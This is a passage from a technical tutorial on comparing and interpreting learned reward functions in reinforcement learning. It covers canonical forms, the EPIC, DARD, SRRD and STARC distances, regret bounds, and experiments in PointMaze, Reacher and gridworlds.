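Shaping lowers the return of every run from s by Φ(s), so it turns V^π(s) into V^π(s) − Φ(s). The value terms then change by Φ(s) − γΦ(X′), which cancels the γΦ(X′) − Φ(s) that shaping added to the reward. Averaging over next states removes redistribution, so the two earlier rewards for the door that sometimes jams give the same output.

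The result is a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, the *advantage function* of the chosen policy:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The advantage is positive if this is better than following π from s onwards. In every state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by how often π takes each action.

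Suppose π stays or advances with equal probability at each step of the chain. The value of B satisfies V(B) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V(B), so V(B) is 0.909. Similarly, V(A) is 0.744, and V(G) is 0. Advancing from A then has a canonical reward of 0 − 0.744 + 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.074, and advancing from B has 1 − 0.909 + 0 = 0.091. Staying has a canonical reward of −0.074 in A and −0.091 in B. Under the shaped reward, the values are −1.256 for A and −4.091 for B, but the four canonical rewards are the same. The arbitrary reward of 10 for going from A to G has no effect, because no policy makes that move.

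Each of the three states has two actions, so there are six advantages. The two advantages in each state must average to zero, which leaves three free numbers. Removing shaping and redistribution from the original 18 dimensions also leaves three.

The canonical form depends on the policy π, so the engineer must use the same policy for every reward. If π always advances, Value-Adjusted Levelling gives the easily learned version of the chain reward, which used the best achievable returns as potentials.

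In practice, the engineer can follow these steps:

1. Fix a policy, such as one that acts at random, and never update it.
2. Run it and train a neural network to predict its return from each state under the reward in question.
3. For each state and action of interest, sample several next states and average R(s, a, X′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(X′).

This requires running the system or a simulator, but not knowing the transition probabilities. For a language model's one-step runs, it amounts to subtracting the chosen policy's average score on each prompt.

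Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating values is slow, and that comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid this kind of computation. They are partly right about large environments, since every reward needs its own value function. But evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding a good one, and the engineer can reuse the same recorded runs for every reward.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that the values could come from a different environment where they are easier to compute. Using those values would still cancel shaping but generally not redistribution.

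Averaging over next states also ties the output to those dynamics. Advancing from B earns 0.091 whether or not the system reaches G. If something later blocked the way, a system trained on this reward would earn 0.091 for every failed attempt, when the original reward would have given it nothing. Skalse and colleagues also tested a version without the averaging, called VALPotential:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(s′)

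This conversion removes shaping but not redistribution. It works only by adding shaping, so its output stays equivalent to the original reward even if the dynamics change.

### The smallest equivalent reward

Another way to pick one member of a class is to choose the one with the smallest sum of squared rewards. *Calculus on MDPs* derives this form by analogy with physics. On a hill, the change in height between two points is the same by every path, and the slope at each point is the *gradient* of the height. Similarly, the effect of shaping on the return depends only on where a run starts and ends and how long it takes. The paper therefore treats states as points, possible transitions as links between them, and the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as a discounted gradient, written grad Φ.

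The matching notion of *divergence* measures how much reward flows out of a state, minus the discounted amount that flows in. If every state has weight 1 and each transition t has a positive weight w(t), it is

(div R)(s) = Σ_out w(t)R(t) − γ Σ_in w(t)R(t)

The two sums run over the transitions that leave s and those that enter it. Every reward splits in exactly one way into a shaping part and a remainder with zero divergence in every state. The two parts are orthogonal, meaning their weighted products sum to zero. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding any nonzero shaping to the remainder makes it larger, so the remainder is the smallest reward in the class.

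To compute the canonical form, the engineer solves div(grad Φ) = div R, which has one equation per state, for the potentials Φ and subtracts grad Φ from R. If γ is below 1 and every state lies on some loop, the potentials are unique too. If the environment has too many states to list, the engineer can represent the potentials with a neural network, trained to minimize the squared rewards that remain on sampled transitions after the subtraction.

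Equal weights seem natural for a short list of transitions, but with continuous quantities such as position or speed, what counts as equal depends on the units and coordinates. The engineer therefore has to choose the weights by deciding which transitions matter most. Conversion never increases the distance between two rewards when that distance is measured with the chosen weights, so a small error in a learned reward cannot become a large one.

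The table compares the results for the chain, with each of the five possible moves counted once in the smallest form. Each column is the same whether the engineer starts from the plain or the shaped reward.

| Move | EPIC | DARD | Value-Adjusted Levelling | Smallest form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.100 | 0 | −0.074 | −0.036 |
| A to B | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.074 | 0.004 |
| Stay in B | −0.133 | −0.275 | −0.091 | −0.040 |
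| B to G | 0.567 | 0.050 | 0.091 | 0.007 |
| Stay in G | −0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.065 |

The squared rewards sum to 1 in the original form, 22.5 in the shaped form and 0.007 in the smallest form. The smallest form is not the easiest to read, because it replaces a single reward for reaching the goal with a small reward for every step spent there.

The canonical form in *Calculus on MDPs* removes only shaping. Skalse and colleagues proved that there is still exactly one smallest reward when redistribution is also treated as harmless. Computing it requires the transition probabilities as well as a list of possible moves.

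### SRRD: working from incomplete records

Sometimes the engineer has only a log of transitions and their rewards, and cannot find out the reward for any other transition. Nyanhongo and colleagues show how this affects EPIC in an environment with eight states. Every transition had a reward of 1 plus shaping from random potentials between −20 and 20, and the correct canonical value was 0. Over 1,000 random draws, EPIC's estimate for one transition was always correct when the log was complete. The estimate's standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77 per cent missing. EPIC divides by the full number of destinations, so each missing reward counts as zero and the potentials no longer cancel.

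Their alternative, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), builds its averages from the moves in the log. It starts with four groups of states: X₁ contains the states that follow s′, X₂ those that follow s, X₃ all the states from which logged moves start, and X₄ the states that follow X₃. Using these groups in an EPIC-style formula leaves some shaping behind:

γ²Φ(X₁) − γΦ(X₂) + γΦ(X₃) − γ²Φ(X₄)

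SRRD cancels each leftover by adding or subtracting the reward for leaving that group. Each new term has a destination, which brings in a potential of its own. SRRD therefore sends X₁ and X₄ to the same destinations X₅, the states that follow X₁, and sends X₂ and X₃ to X₆, the states that follow X₂. The new leftovers then cancel in pairs. The full conversion has eight terms:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, X₁) − R(s, U, X₂) − γR(X₃, U, X₄) + γ²R(X₁, U, X₅) − γR(X₂, U, X₆) + γR(X₃, U, X₆) − γ²R(X₄, U, X₅)]

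To apply it, the engineer looks up the states that follow s and s′ in the log, then the states that follow those, and averages the logged rewards between the groups. Most of the terms follow moves in the order they happened, so the log is likely to contain them. The last two terms may pair states with no logged move between them, but the log should contain at least some of the moves they need, because X₁ is part of X₄, and X₂, which leaves out states that end a run, is part of X₃.

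The cancellation is exact only if a reward is available for every pair that the formula uses. If the log has gaps, the cancellation is approximate, and the theoretical argument for preferring SRRD to EPIC and DARD assumes that few of the forward moves are missing. SRRD also takes more computation than EPIC because, for each transition, it averages over pairs of sampled states instead of single states. Like DARD, it does not in general add pure shaping, so its output is better suited to comparing rewards than to training.

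A reward model can score any transition, so it never has gaps of this kind. SRRD is still useful if the engineer doesn't trust the model's scores outside its training data and wants to use only transitions that occurred.

### Choosing a conversion

Converting a reward in a way that does not depend on the dynamics requires scoring transitions that the reward model never saw in training. A conversion can instead stay close to the training data, but it then relies on the present dynamics continuing.

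| Conversion | What it needs | Do impossible moves affect it? | Does it remove S′-redistribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | A reward it can query anywhere, and distributions of states and actions | Yes | No |
| DARD | A reward it can query, a transition model and a distribution of actions | Sometimes, through the last term | No |
| Value-Adjusted Levelling | A fixed policy, its values under each reward, and sampled next states | No | Yes |
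| VALPotential | A fixed policy and its values under each reward | Not on possible moves | No |
| Smallest form, shaping only | A list of possible transitions, with weights | No | No |
| Smallest form, shaping and redistribution | Transition probabilities and weights | No | Yes |
| SRRD | A log of transitions and rewards | Not if it uses only logged moves | No |

If the engineer knows what the new environment will be like, Skalse and colleagues recommend sampling next states from it instead of from the old one. Value-Adjusted Levelling then covers the moves that will matter, but it still relies on the reward model's scores for them. If those moves were impossible during training, the scores may be no better than the arbitrary 10, and no conversion can correct them without new data.

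When the future dynamics are uncertain, the engineer can convert two rewards with both Value-Adjusted Levelling and EPIC. If the rewards match under Value-Adjusted Levelling but not under EPIC, they rank all policies identically under the current dynamics and differ only in how they divide reward among next states, including states that an action cannot currently reach. The engineer can then collect more human judgements on the transitions where the rewards differ before the environment changes.

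## Comparing rewards and predicting regret

Once two rewards are in canonical form, an engineer can measure the distance between them. If this distance predicts regret, the engineer can judge candidate rewards without training a policy on each one.

Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because the result depends on scale. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward with tiny values is very close to its own negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders. A useful distance therefore has to remove differences in scale as well as shaping.

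### From canonical form to distance

EPIC, DARD and SRRD remove scale by using the *Pearson distance*. The engineer draws transitions from a coverage distribution, works out the value of each one in both canonical rewards, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two lists. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

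In the chain of three states, directly comparing the original reward with its shaped version over the five possible moves gives a correlation of −0.86 and a distance of 0.96, so the two look nearly opposite. After conversion, the distance is 0. However, the learned reward with an arbitrary 10 for the impossible move from A to G has an EPIC distance of 0.70 from the original over the same five moves, about the same as two unrelated rewards.

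STARC distances allow more choice. The engineer converts both rewards with a method that removes shaping and S'-redistribution, such as Value-Adjusted Levelling, and divides each result by its *norm*, a measure of its overall size. The norm can be, for example, the sum of the absolute values, the square root of the sum of squares, or the gap in expected return between the best and worst policies. The engineer then measures the distance between the two rescaled rewards, usually also with a norm. If both steps use the square root of the sum of squares, the distance ranges from 0 to 2.

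### EPIC's bound on regret

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If R is the true reward and R̂ the learned one, the regret of following the best policy for R̂ is at most

16K‖R‖₂ / (1 − γ) × D(R, R̂)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. The constant K describes how well the coverage distribution matches what the optimal policies for R and R̂ do. No transition may be more than K times as likely at any step under either policy as it is in the coverage distribution. If one of the policies makes a certain move half the time and the move is only 1 per cent of the sample, K is at least 50. If the sample leaves the move out altogether, no value of K is large enough and the bound does not apply.

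The reasoning behind bounds of this kind is fairly short. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for a policy's expected return under two rewards that have already been through conversion and rescaling. If the rewards differ by e on average over the coverage distribution, they differ by at most Ke on average over the transitions that a policy actually makes, and adding up the discounted steps gives a difference in return of at most U = Ke / (1 − γ). Now take any policy π₁, and a policy π₂ that does at least as well under the second reward. Then

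J₁(π₁) ≤ J₂(π₁) + U ≤ J₂(π₂) + U ≤ J₁(π₂) + 2U

so switching from π₁ to π₂ costs at most 2U under the first reward.

In practice the bound is very loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, regret can never exceed 2 / (1 − γ) anyway, so the bound improves on that limit only if K times the distance is below one eighth. Sampling all combinations of state, action and next state uniformly guarantees that K is at most the number of combinations. For a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, that is 40,000, and if K were that large, the distance would have to be below about 0.000003. The theorem is more useful for showing that regret disappears as the distance shrinks than for calculating how much regret to expect.

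The main advantage of the regret bound is that it holds in environments nobody has tested. Calculating an EPIC distance doesn't require the transition dynamics, which affect the bound only through K. Gleave and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where one reward function rewards following a path and the other penalises falling off a cliff beside it. If the robot always moves as intended, both have the same best policy, so training on each would reveal no difference. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for the cliff reward takes a safer route. The EPIC distance between the two is 0.27 whether or not the floor is slippery.

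### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues ask for more than this. They call a distance d *sound* if, in a given environment, there is a constant U such that, for any two rewards and any two policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The bracketed term is the gap between the best and worst possible returns under the first reward. A sound distance therefore limits regret as a fraction of this gap for every pair of policies.

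The corridor example shows why it matters to consider every pair. With door A open, the learned reward that swapped rooms B and C has zero regret, but its preference for C over B would lose 6 out of a possible 9. A sound distance between the two rewards therefore cannot be zero, so the engineer can see the problem before anybody locks door A.

A distance is *complete* if the reverse also holds, so that a large distance always means that serious regret is possible. Formally, there must be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

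J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

If all policies have equal value under each of the two rewards, the distance must also be zero. Up to the constants, soundness ensures that a small distance means low worst-case regret, and completeness ensures that a large distance means high worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance has both properties when there are finitely many states and actions. They also proved that any two distances with both properties are within constant factors of each other, so there is little room for a fundamentally better one. The constants can be large, however, and choosing between STARC distances is an empirical matter.

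EPIC is neither sound nor complete. It has a regret bound, but the bound includes the factor ‖R‖₂, which can be very large even when the part of the reward that a policy can influence is tiny.

Suppose two rewards for the chain both give 1,000 for the impossible move from A to G, but the first gives 1 for moving from B to G and the second gives −1. They rank policies in opposite orders, so a system that starts in A and optimises the second reward loses all of the 0.9 available under the first. Yet if the coverage distribution pairs states at random, the EPIC distance between the rewards is only about 0.0009, because the 1,000 they share is much larger than their disagreement. The regret bound still holds, because the first reward is so large that the bound exceeds 800. After Value-Adjusted Levelling, the two rewards are exact opposites.

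A defender of EPIC could reply that the two rewards are similar. If there were a shortcut from A to G, an optimal policy under either reward would take it, and their single point of difference would hardly matter. Skalse and colleagues accept that EPIC's independence from the dynamics is deliberate, and they extended its bound to all pairs of policies and all dynamics, with ‖R‖₂ still in the formula. Their objection seems decisive for a system that will run in a known environment. But no distance can be complete when the environment is unknown. As Gleave and colleagues observe, if the next state is random whatever the system does, all policies get the same return and regret is zero for any pair of rewards.

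DARD has weaker theoretical support. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for it, and Skalse and colleagues found a counterexample to completeness. In their example, three states follow each other in a loop whatever the system does, and two rewards differ only on impossible transitions. All policies are equally good under either reward, but the DARD distance between the two rewards is positive.

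### Predicting success in a new maze

In the main test of EPIC, Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from data generated with the true reward. One came from regression on the reward values and one from comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward alongside a policy that imitates the demonstrator. One of these two rewards depended only on the state, and the other depended on the state and the action.

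They then measured each reward's distance from the true one, trained new policies on it nine times, and scored the policies with the true reward. They did this in the original maze and in one with the wall moved to where a policy from the original maze would run into it. The table gives EPIC distances multiplied by 1,000. The coverage distribution came from a random policy, an expert, or a mixture that switched between the two with probability 0.05 at each step.

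| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixed | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
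| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances separate the two good rewards from the two bad ones among the four learned rewards by a wide margin, even for a maze that was not used to calculate them. They are less useful for choosing between the two good ones. The reward learned from comparisons was further from the true reward than the one learned from regression, but it did better in the new maze. Both did better there than the true reward, which suggests that the remaining differences had more to do with training than with the rewards.

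The usual check, evaluating the policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards, would not have revealed the problem. Those policies earned −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as much as policies trained on the true reward. Only policies trained from scratch on the adversarial rewards failed. The rewards were apparently adequate for the transitions that the first policies made, but poor for others.

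Gleave and colleagues also tried two simpler distances. The first is based on the correlation between two rewards' returns over whole runs. When runs start in different states, shaping can move this distance anywhere between 0 and 1. On a task where a point moves along a line, it was 0.56 for two equivalent rewards. The second searches for the equivalent version of one reward that is closest to the other. On the same task, it was 0.58 for two equivalent rewards because the search missed the best match. It also took 31 hours for a set of comparisons that EPIC completed in under two.

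### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward in the table, Mirage, to make their own method fail. It matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A policy trained on it heads for that spot and does as badly as one trained on the worst adversarial reward.

With random coverage, Mirage was closer to the true reward than any learned reward was, because random movement rarely reaches the spot. The expert is even less likely to go there, so with expert coverage Mirage's measured distance from the true reward was the same as the true reward's distance from itself, which wasn't exactly zero because of estimation error. The mixed policy often got round the wall and then wandered, so it reached the spot often enough to raise the distance to 397.

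The result follows directly from K. Transitions near the spot are rare in the random sample but common under a policy that optimises Mirage, so K is very large and a small distance guarantees almost nothing. Any test that treats the reward as a black box, including training a policy on it, has the same weakness. The mixture succeeded in this maze but is not guaranteed to find a mirage elsewhere.

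### When EPIC's imagined transitions mislead

The learned rewards in PointMaze were unusually easy for EPIC. The true reward there did not depend on the next state, so the learned rewards mostly ignored it, and asking them about impossible destinations did little harm. Wulfe and colleagues tested tasks in which it could do more. One was a modified version of Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. They trained rewards on a shaped version of the true reward, repeated the whole procedure five times, and obtained these averages with random coverage, again multiplying distances by 1,000:

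| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
| Regression, with random next states in training | 27.3 | 30.9 | 80.4 |
| Comparisons | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward earned a return of 82.4. Policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons earned less than half as much as those trained on the reward learned by regression, yet EPIC measured the comparison reward as closer to the true reward. DARD ranked the two correctly. With expert coverage, the EPIC distances were nearly equal, at 170 for the comparison reward and 175 for the regression reward, while the DARD distances were 251 and 184.

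The middle row helps to explain EPIC's error. When Wulfe and colleagues also trained the regression reward on random pairings of states, its EPIC distance fell by 85 per cent but its return hardly changed. Most of the original distance had therefore come from transitions that didn't affect the policy. They also hand-built a reward that was correct up to shaping on every possible move and random on impossible ones. Its EPIC distance was 529 and its DARD distance was zero, and policies trained on it earned a return of 83.4.

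This is good evidence that EPIC can raise false alarms about learned rewards when the dynamics stay the same. The evidence that DARD can predict regret is weaker. It ordered the two realistic rewards correctly, but nobody could have predicted returns of 82 and 33 from distances of 49.7 and 63.5. DARD did worse than EPIC in PointMaze, where the time steps are tiny. A regression reward with reasonable returns had a DARD distance of 195 there, compared with an EPIC distance of 14.8. Making the time steps five times longer reduced the DARD distance to 16.3.

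DARD also depends on its transition model. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts a collision because collisions are so rare in the data. Two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions might then appear equivalent, unless the coverage distribution includes collisions.

### Tests on many small environments

Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, created 49,152 pairs of rewards, and measured how closely 223 distances correlated with regret. With the square root of the sum of squares as the norm throughout, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance based on Value-Adjusted Levelling. Switching the STARC distance to sums of absolute values raised its correlation to 0.873.

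The choice of norm mattered as much as the choice of conversion. With one combination of norms based on the largest single value, EPIC's conversion had a correlation with regret of only 0.052, probably because one odd transition can then determine the whole distance. With the same norms for both, Value-Adjusted Levelling beat EPIC's conversion in 40 of 42 cases. The version that removes only shaping did about as well as the full one when the norm gave impossible transitions no weight, so engineers can use it in that case to avoid averaging over next states.

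The test somewhat favours STARC, because it measured regret in the same environment whose dynamics STARC had used. It does not show how well the distance would predict regret if the dynamics changed. The environments were also random and tiny, and a correlation of 0.856 leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained.

Estimating the distance in a large environment is harder. Skalse and colleagues tested this with hand-written rewards in the standard version of Reacher, on the scale from 0 to 2. The distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates are in the right order, but their values are wrong, probably because every random error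 adds to the distance. An engineer could use such estimates to rank candidate rewards, but not to decide whether the best candidate is good enough.

### SRRD and incomplete data

To support SRRD, their method for incomplete logs, Nyanhongo and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much shaping each conversion can leave behind when moves are missing. As a fraction of the largest possible canonical reward, the limit is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. These limits describe the worst case for a log with few forward moves missing.

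The first experiment, from 2025, measured the distance between separate samples of a reward and a shaped copy of it on a twenty-by-twenty grid. Ideally, this distance would be zero. With more data, the SRRD distance fell towards zero sooner than the others. When the robot could move only to neighbouring cells, the samples always covered less than 10 per cent of all conceivable transitions. In that setting, EPIC did hardly better than comparing the unprocessed rewards, and SRRD was clearly the best.

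Their second experiment used the distances to identify which agent had produced a piece of behaviour. They gave several agents a set of rewards each, either hand-written or learned from the agent's behaviour, and then used the rewards closest to a new reward to identify its agent. The seven domains included the video game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. With hand-written rewards in StarCraft II, accuracy was 65.5 per cent without conversion, 67.4 with EPIC, 69.5 with DARD and 76.5 with SRRD. Across the 28 combinations of domain and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. Its advantage was usually smaller with rewards from inverse reinforcement learning, perhaps because those rewards differed in ways other than shaping.

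Both experiments test whether similar rewards can be recognised, which is easier than predicting how much a policy will lose by optimising the wrong one. Nyanhongo and colleagues did not measure the regret of trained policies, and they left STARC out of the comparison. SRRD is therefore a reasonable choice for grouping rewards from incomplete logs, but there is less reason to use it to decide whether a reward is safe to optimise.

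### Choosing the coverage distribution

Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, and they also tested deliberately bad samples. When they confined a random policy to a small square that excluded the goal, the regression reward's distance rose to 705, above the worse adversarial reward's 558, and Mirage's was 0.03. When they drew states at random, regardless of whether one could follow another, the learned rewards stayed in the right order, but their distances were closer together, between 398 and 628, and Mirage's was still 0.06.

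A mixture of random and competent behaviour is a sensible starting sample. The bound is tightest when the sample resembles what the optimal policies do, so it also makes sense to add some runs from a policy trained on the learned reward, even a half-trained one. Training that policy uses up part of the computation saved, but it is more likely than a random policy to find behaviour that the learned reward overrates. Rare events with serious consequences, such as collisions, may have to be added by hand. If the system will run somewhere new, the sample should come from there or from a simulation of it.

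The same choice arises with language models, where the coverage distribution is a set of prompts and responses. Each reward model's average score on each prompt should be subtracted before calculating the correlation. Suppose one model scores two answers to a cooking prompt 5.5 and 4.5, and two answers to a tax prompt 2.5 and 1.5, while another scores the same answers 4.5, 5.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The raw correlation is 0.8, because both models score the cooking answers above the tax answers. After centring, it is −1, because the models rank the two answers to each prompt in opposite orders.

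### Working without a true reward

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare a learned reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models with different methods or data and looking for clusters among them. They reason that a result is more likely to be correct if several methods reach it. Agreement is weak evidence if the models were trained on the same data, since they may share a mistake.

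A better option is to build one good reference reward. EPIC, DARD, SRRD and STARC distances all obey the triangle inequality, so if a reference reward is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.03 of the reference, the learned reward is within 0.08 of the true reward. Wulfe and colleagues propose fitting the reference to a small set of demonstrations hand-labelled by experts, then using it to choose between rewards learned from a much larger unlabelled set. However, confirming that the reference is within 0.05 of the true reward takes at least some queries to the true reward.

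Reward distances may also be useful without an estimate of the true reward. An engineer who retrains a reward function on new data can measure its distance from the deployed version to see whether much has changed. A small distance supports deploying the new version, provided the old one was sound.

### Signs of a misleading distance

The clearest warning is a distance that changes greatly with the coverage distribution. Across the three main samples in PointMaze, the EPIC distances of the learned rewards varied by less than a factor of two, while Mirage's distance ranged from 0.05 to 397.

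Repeating the calculation with fresh samples can also help. For the learned rewards, the margin of error was below 1 per cent of the distance. For Mirage with random coverage, the estimate of 17.0 had a 95 per cent interval from 3.5 to 35.2, presumably because it depended heavily on a few visits to the rewarding spot. But repetition cannot reveal an error in places the samples never cover, and with expert coverage Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward however many times the calculation was repeated. A sample in which nearly every reward is zero is also uninformative, and if all of them are zero the correlation is undefined.

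Measuring a few distances whose correct values are known is a useful check on the estimates. A reward should be at distance zero from a shaped copy of itself and at the maximum distance from its negative. In the Reacher test by Skalse and colleagues, an engineer could have seen immediately from the shaped copy's distance of 0.90 that the estimates were too high, and by roughly how much.

When the distance between two rewards is unexpectedly large, Wulfe and colleagues advise examining the cases where they differ before using the new one. If those cases are all impossible moves, the difference matters only if the dynamics change. If they are ordinary moves, someone has to work out which reward is wrong, and that requires a version of the reward that a person can read.

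## Rewriting a reward in a simpler form for inspection

A person can check a trained system by studying its behaviour or the reward behind it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that the reward will often be easier to understand, because a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. In an example they borrow from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns, but knows where the car will end up. Michaud and colleagues expect the gap in complexity between behaviour and goals to widen as systems become more capable, since people's goals will stay about as complicated as they are now.

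Researchers have tried several general tools for examining neural networks on learned reward functions. A *saliency map* shows how strongly the reward responds to a small change in each pixel of an image, and an *occlusion map* shows how the reward changes when the engineer blurs one region at a time. Both suggest what the reward depends on, and the engineer can test these guesses with hand-made inputs.

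In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. A network fitted to this reward matched it closely, but the saliency map showed that its output depended almost entirely on the picture after each move. Computing the true reward also requires the picture before the move, which shows where the goal is. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which is normally the case only when the agent is standing on it. To test this, they deleted the block from the picture, and the network's output was close to 1. When they added a second block, the output was close to 0 even though the agent had reached one of the two.

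This fault did little harm in a new grid with two goals. The outputs were quite different from the true rewards, but policies trained on them did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The fault would do a lot of harm if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the agent would head for that object and earn nothing.

A reward fitted to the video game Seaquest depended mainly on the score display. Removing the display made the reward's outputs much noisier, but a policy trained on them still earned 540 points, or 58 per cent of what a policy trained on the true reward earned. A policy trained with the display in place had earned 41 per cent. General inspection tools therefore flag many changes in output that don't matter for behaviour. Michaud and colleagues concluded that inspecting rewards requires methods that use their mathematical structure, and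 Jenner and Gleave developed one.

### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

Their framework needs a definition of equivalence and a cost J that stands for how hard a reward is to read. The rewritten reward r′ is the cheapest one equivalent to the learned reward r:

r′ = argmin J(r̂), over all r̂ equivalent to r

Jenner and Gleave treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping, so the rewritten reward ranks policies the same way as the learned one under any dynamics. They don't allow rescaling, because the search could then lower its objective by shrinking all rewards towards zero without making them easier to understand.

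No formula captures everything that makes a reward readable, so they suggest using several costs and showing the user the best result for each. They tested two. The *sparsity* cost is low when most rewards are near zero, so that a reader can concentrate on the exceptions:

J = E[f(r(s, a, s′))]

The *smoothness* cost is low when consecutive rewards are similar, so that a reader can follow the trend:

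J = E[f(rₜ − rₜ₊₁)]

In both cases f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). The logarithmic version penalizes large values less. Raising a reward from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the penalty, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.18, so a few large rewards among many zeros incur a relatively small penalty.

The chain of three states shows why these costs use absolute values instead of squares. The table counts each possible move once.

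| Move | Shaped reward | Smallest sum of squares | Smallest sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.2 | −0.036 | 0 |
| A to B | 2.5 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Stay in B | −0.5 | −0.040 | 0 |
| B to G | −4 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Stay in G | 0 | 0.065 | 0.111 |

A squared penalty barely penalizes small values, so the search leaves a little reward everywhere. With an absolute-value penalty, the search puts everything into a single reward for being at the goal, and a logarithmic penalty gives the same result. The original reward instead gave 1 for arriving, but with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 0.111 for every later step at the goal is worth the same.

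In a large environment, a neural network Φ_θ with adjustable parameters θ supplies the potentials. The engineer samples transitions, records the learned reward for each, and trains the network to minimise the cost of

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ_θ(s′) − Φ_θ(s)

With the absolute-value sparsity cost, each transition contributes this gradient:

sign(r′) × [γ∇Φ_θ(s′) − ∇Φ_θ(s)]

Computing this expression requires evaluating the learned reward but not differentiating it, so the method works on any reward that gives a number for a transition, however it was built or trained.

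The choice of transitions matters here too. If the engineer samples only runs that go straight from A to G and stay there, potentials of 0.9, 1 and 0 bring every sampled reward to zero, and the plot is blank. The sample also needs to include some waiting and wrong turns.

### Results on hand-made and learned rewards

Jenner and Gleave first used shaping to disguise simple rewards in a ten-by-ten gridworld. One reward gave 1 at a single goal square, and another encouraged the agent to follow a diagonal path. They shaped each with the distance to the goal, with the negative of that distance, and with random potentials. In every case the search recovered something close to the original. The path reward is a useful test because it isn't sparse. Minimizing the sparsity cost still recovered it because the shaped versions had even higher costs. The choice between absolute values and logarithms made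 very little difference.

Learned rewards in the same gridworlds were much harder to simplify. Processing often made the goal a little easier to see in rewards learned from simulated comparisons, but the pictures were still very noisy. Rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning were further from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference. This fits the PointMaze results, since the gridworld pictures also show transitions that the original policies rarely made.

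The method did better in mountain car, a standard control task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. There are infinitely many transitions, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time during expert runs. They learned one reward from simulated comparisons based on the true reward. They learned another from comparisons based on the true reward shaped with the best achievable return from each state, to imitate people who give credit for progress. Both learned rewards became clearly simpler, especially the one learned from shaped feedback, though some noise remained in both. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost.

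### What the remaining noise means

Jenner and Gleave also ran the search on versions of the true mountain-car reward that had been shaped by hand. The search recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant, from two versions with simple shaping, and greatly simplified a third with more complex shaping. Since the search can remove shaping, they infer that the noise left in the learned rewards is probably real error.

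This inference is strongest in the gridworlds, where the search had a separate potential for every square. With absolute values, the problem is also convex, so every local minimum is a global one. If every move succeeds, S′-redistribution affects only impossible moves. A learned reward that ranked all policies correctly would then differ from the true one only by shaping and scale, and the search would have made it just as simple. The noise therefore means that the learned reward misranks at least some policies, though not necessarily the best ones.

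The evidence is weaker for mountain car. A small network can represent only fairly smooth potentials, so some of the noise could be shaping that the search failed to remove. A very flexible network can remove too much, flattening almost any reward along runs that never visit the same state twice. An engineer could guard against both problems by trying networks of several sizes and plotting the results on transitions that the search did not use.

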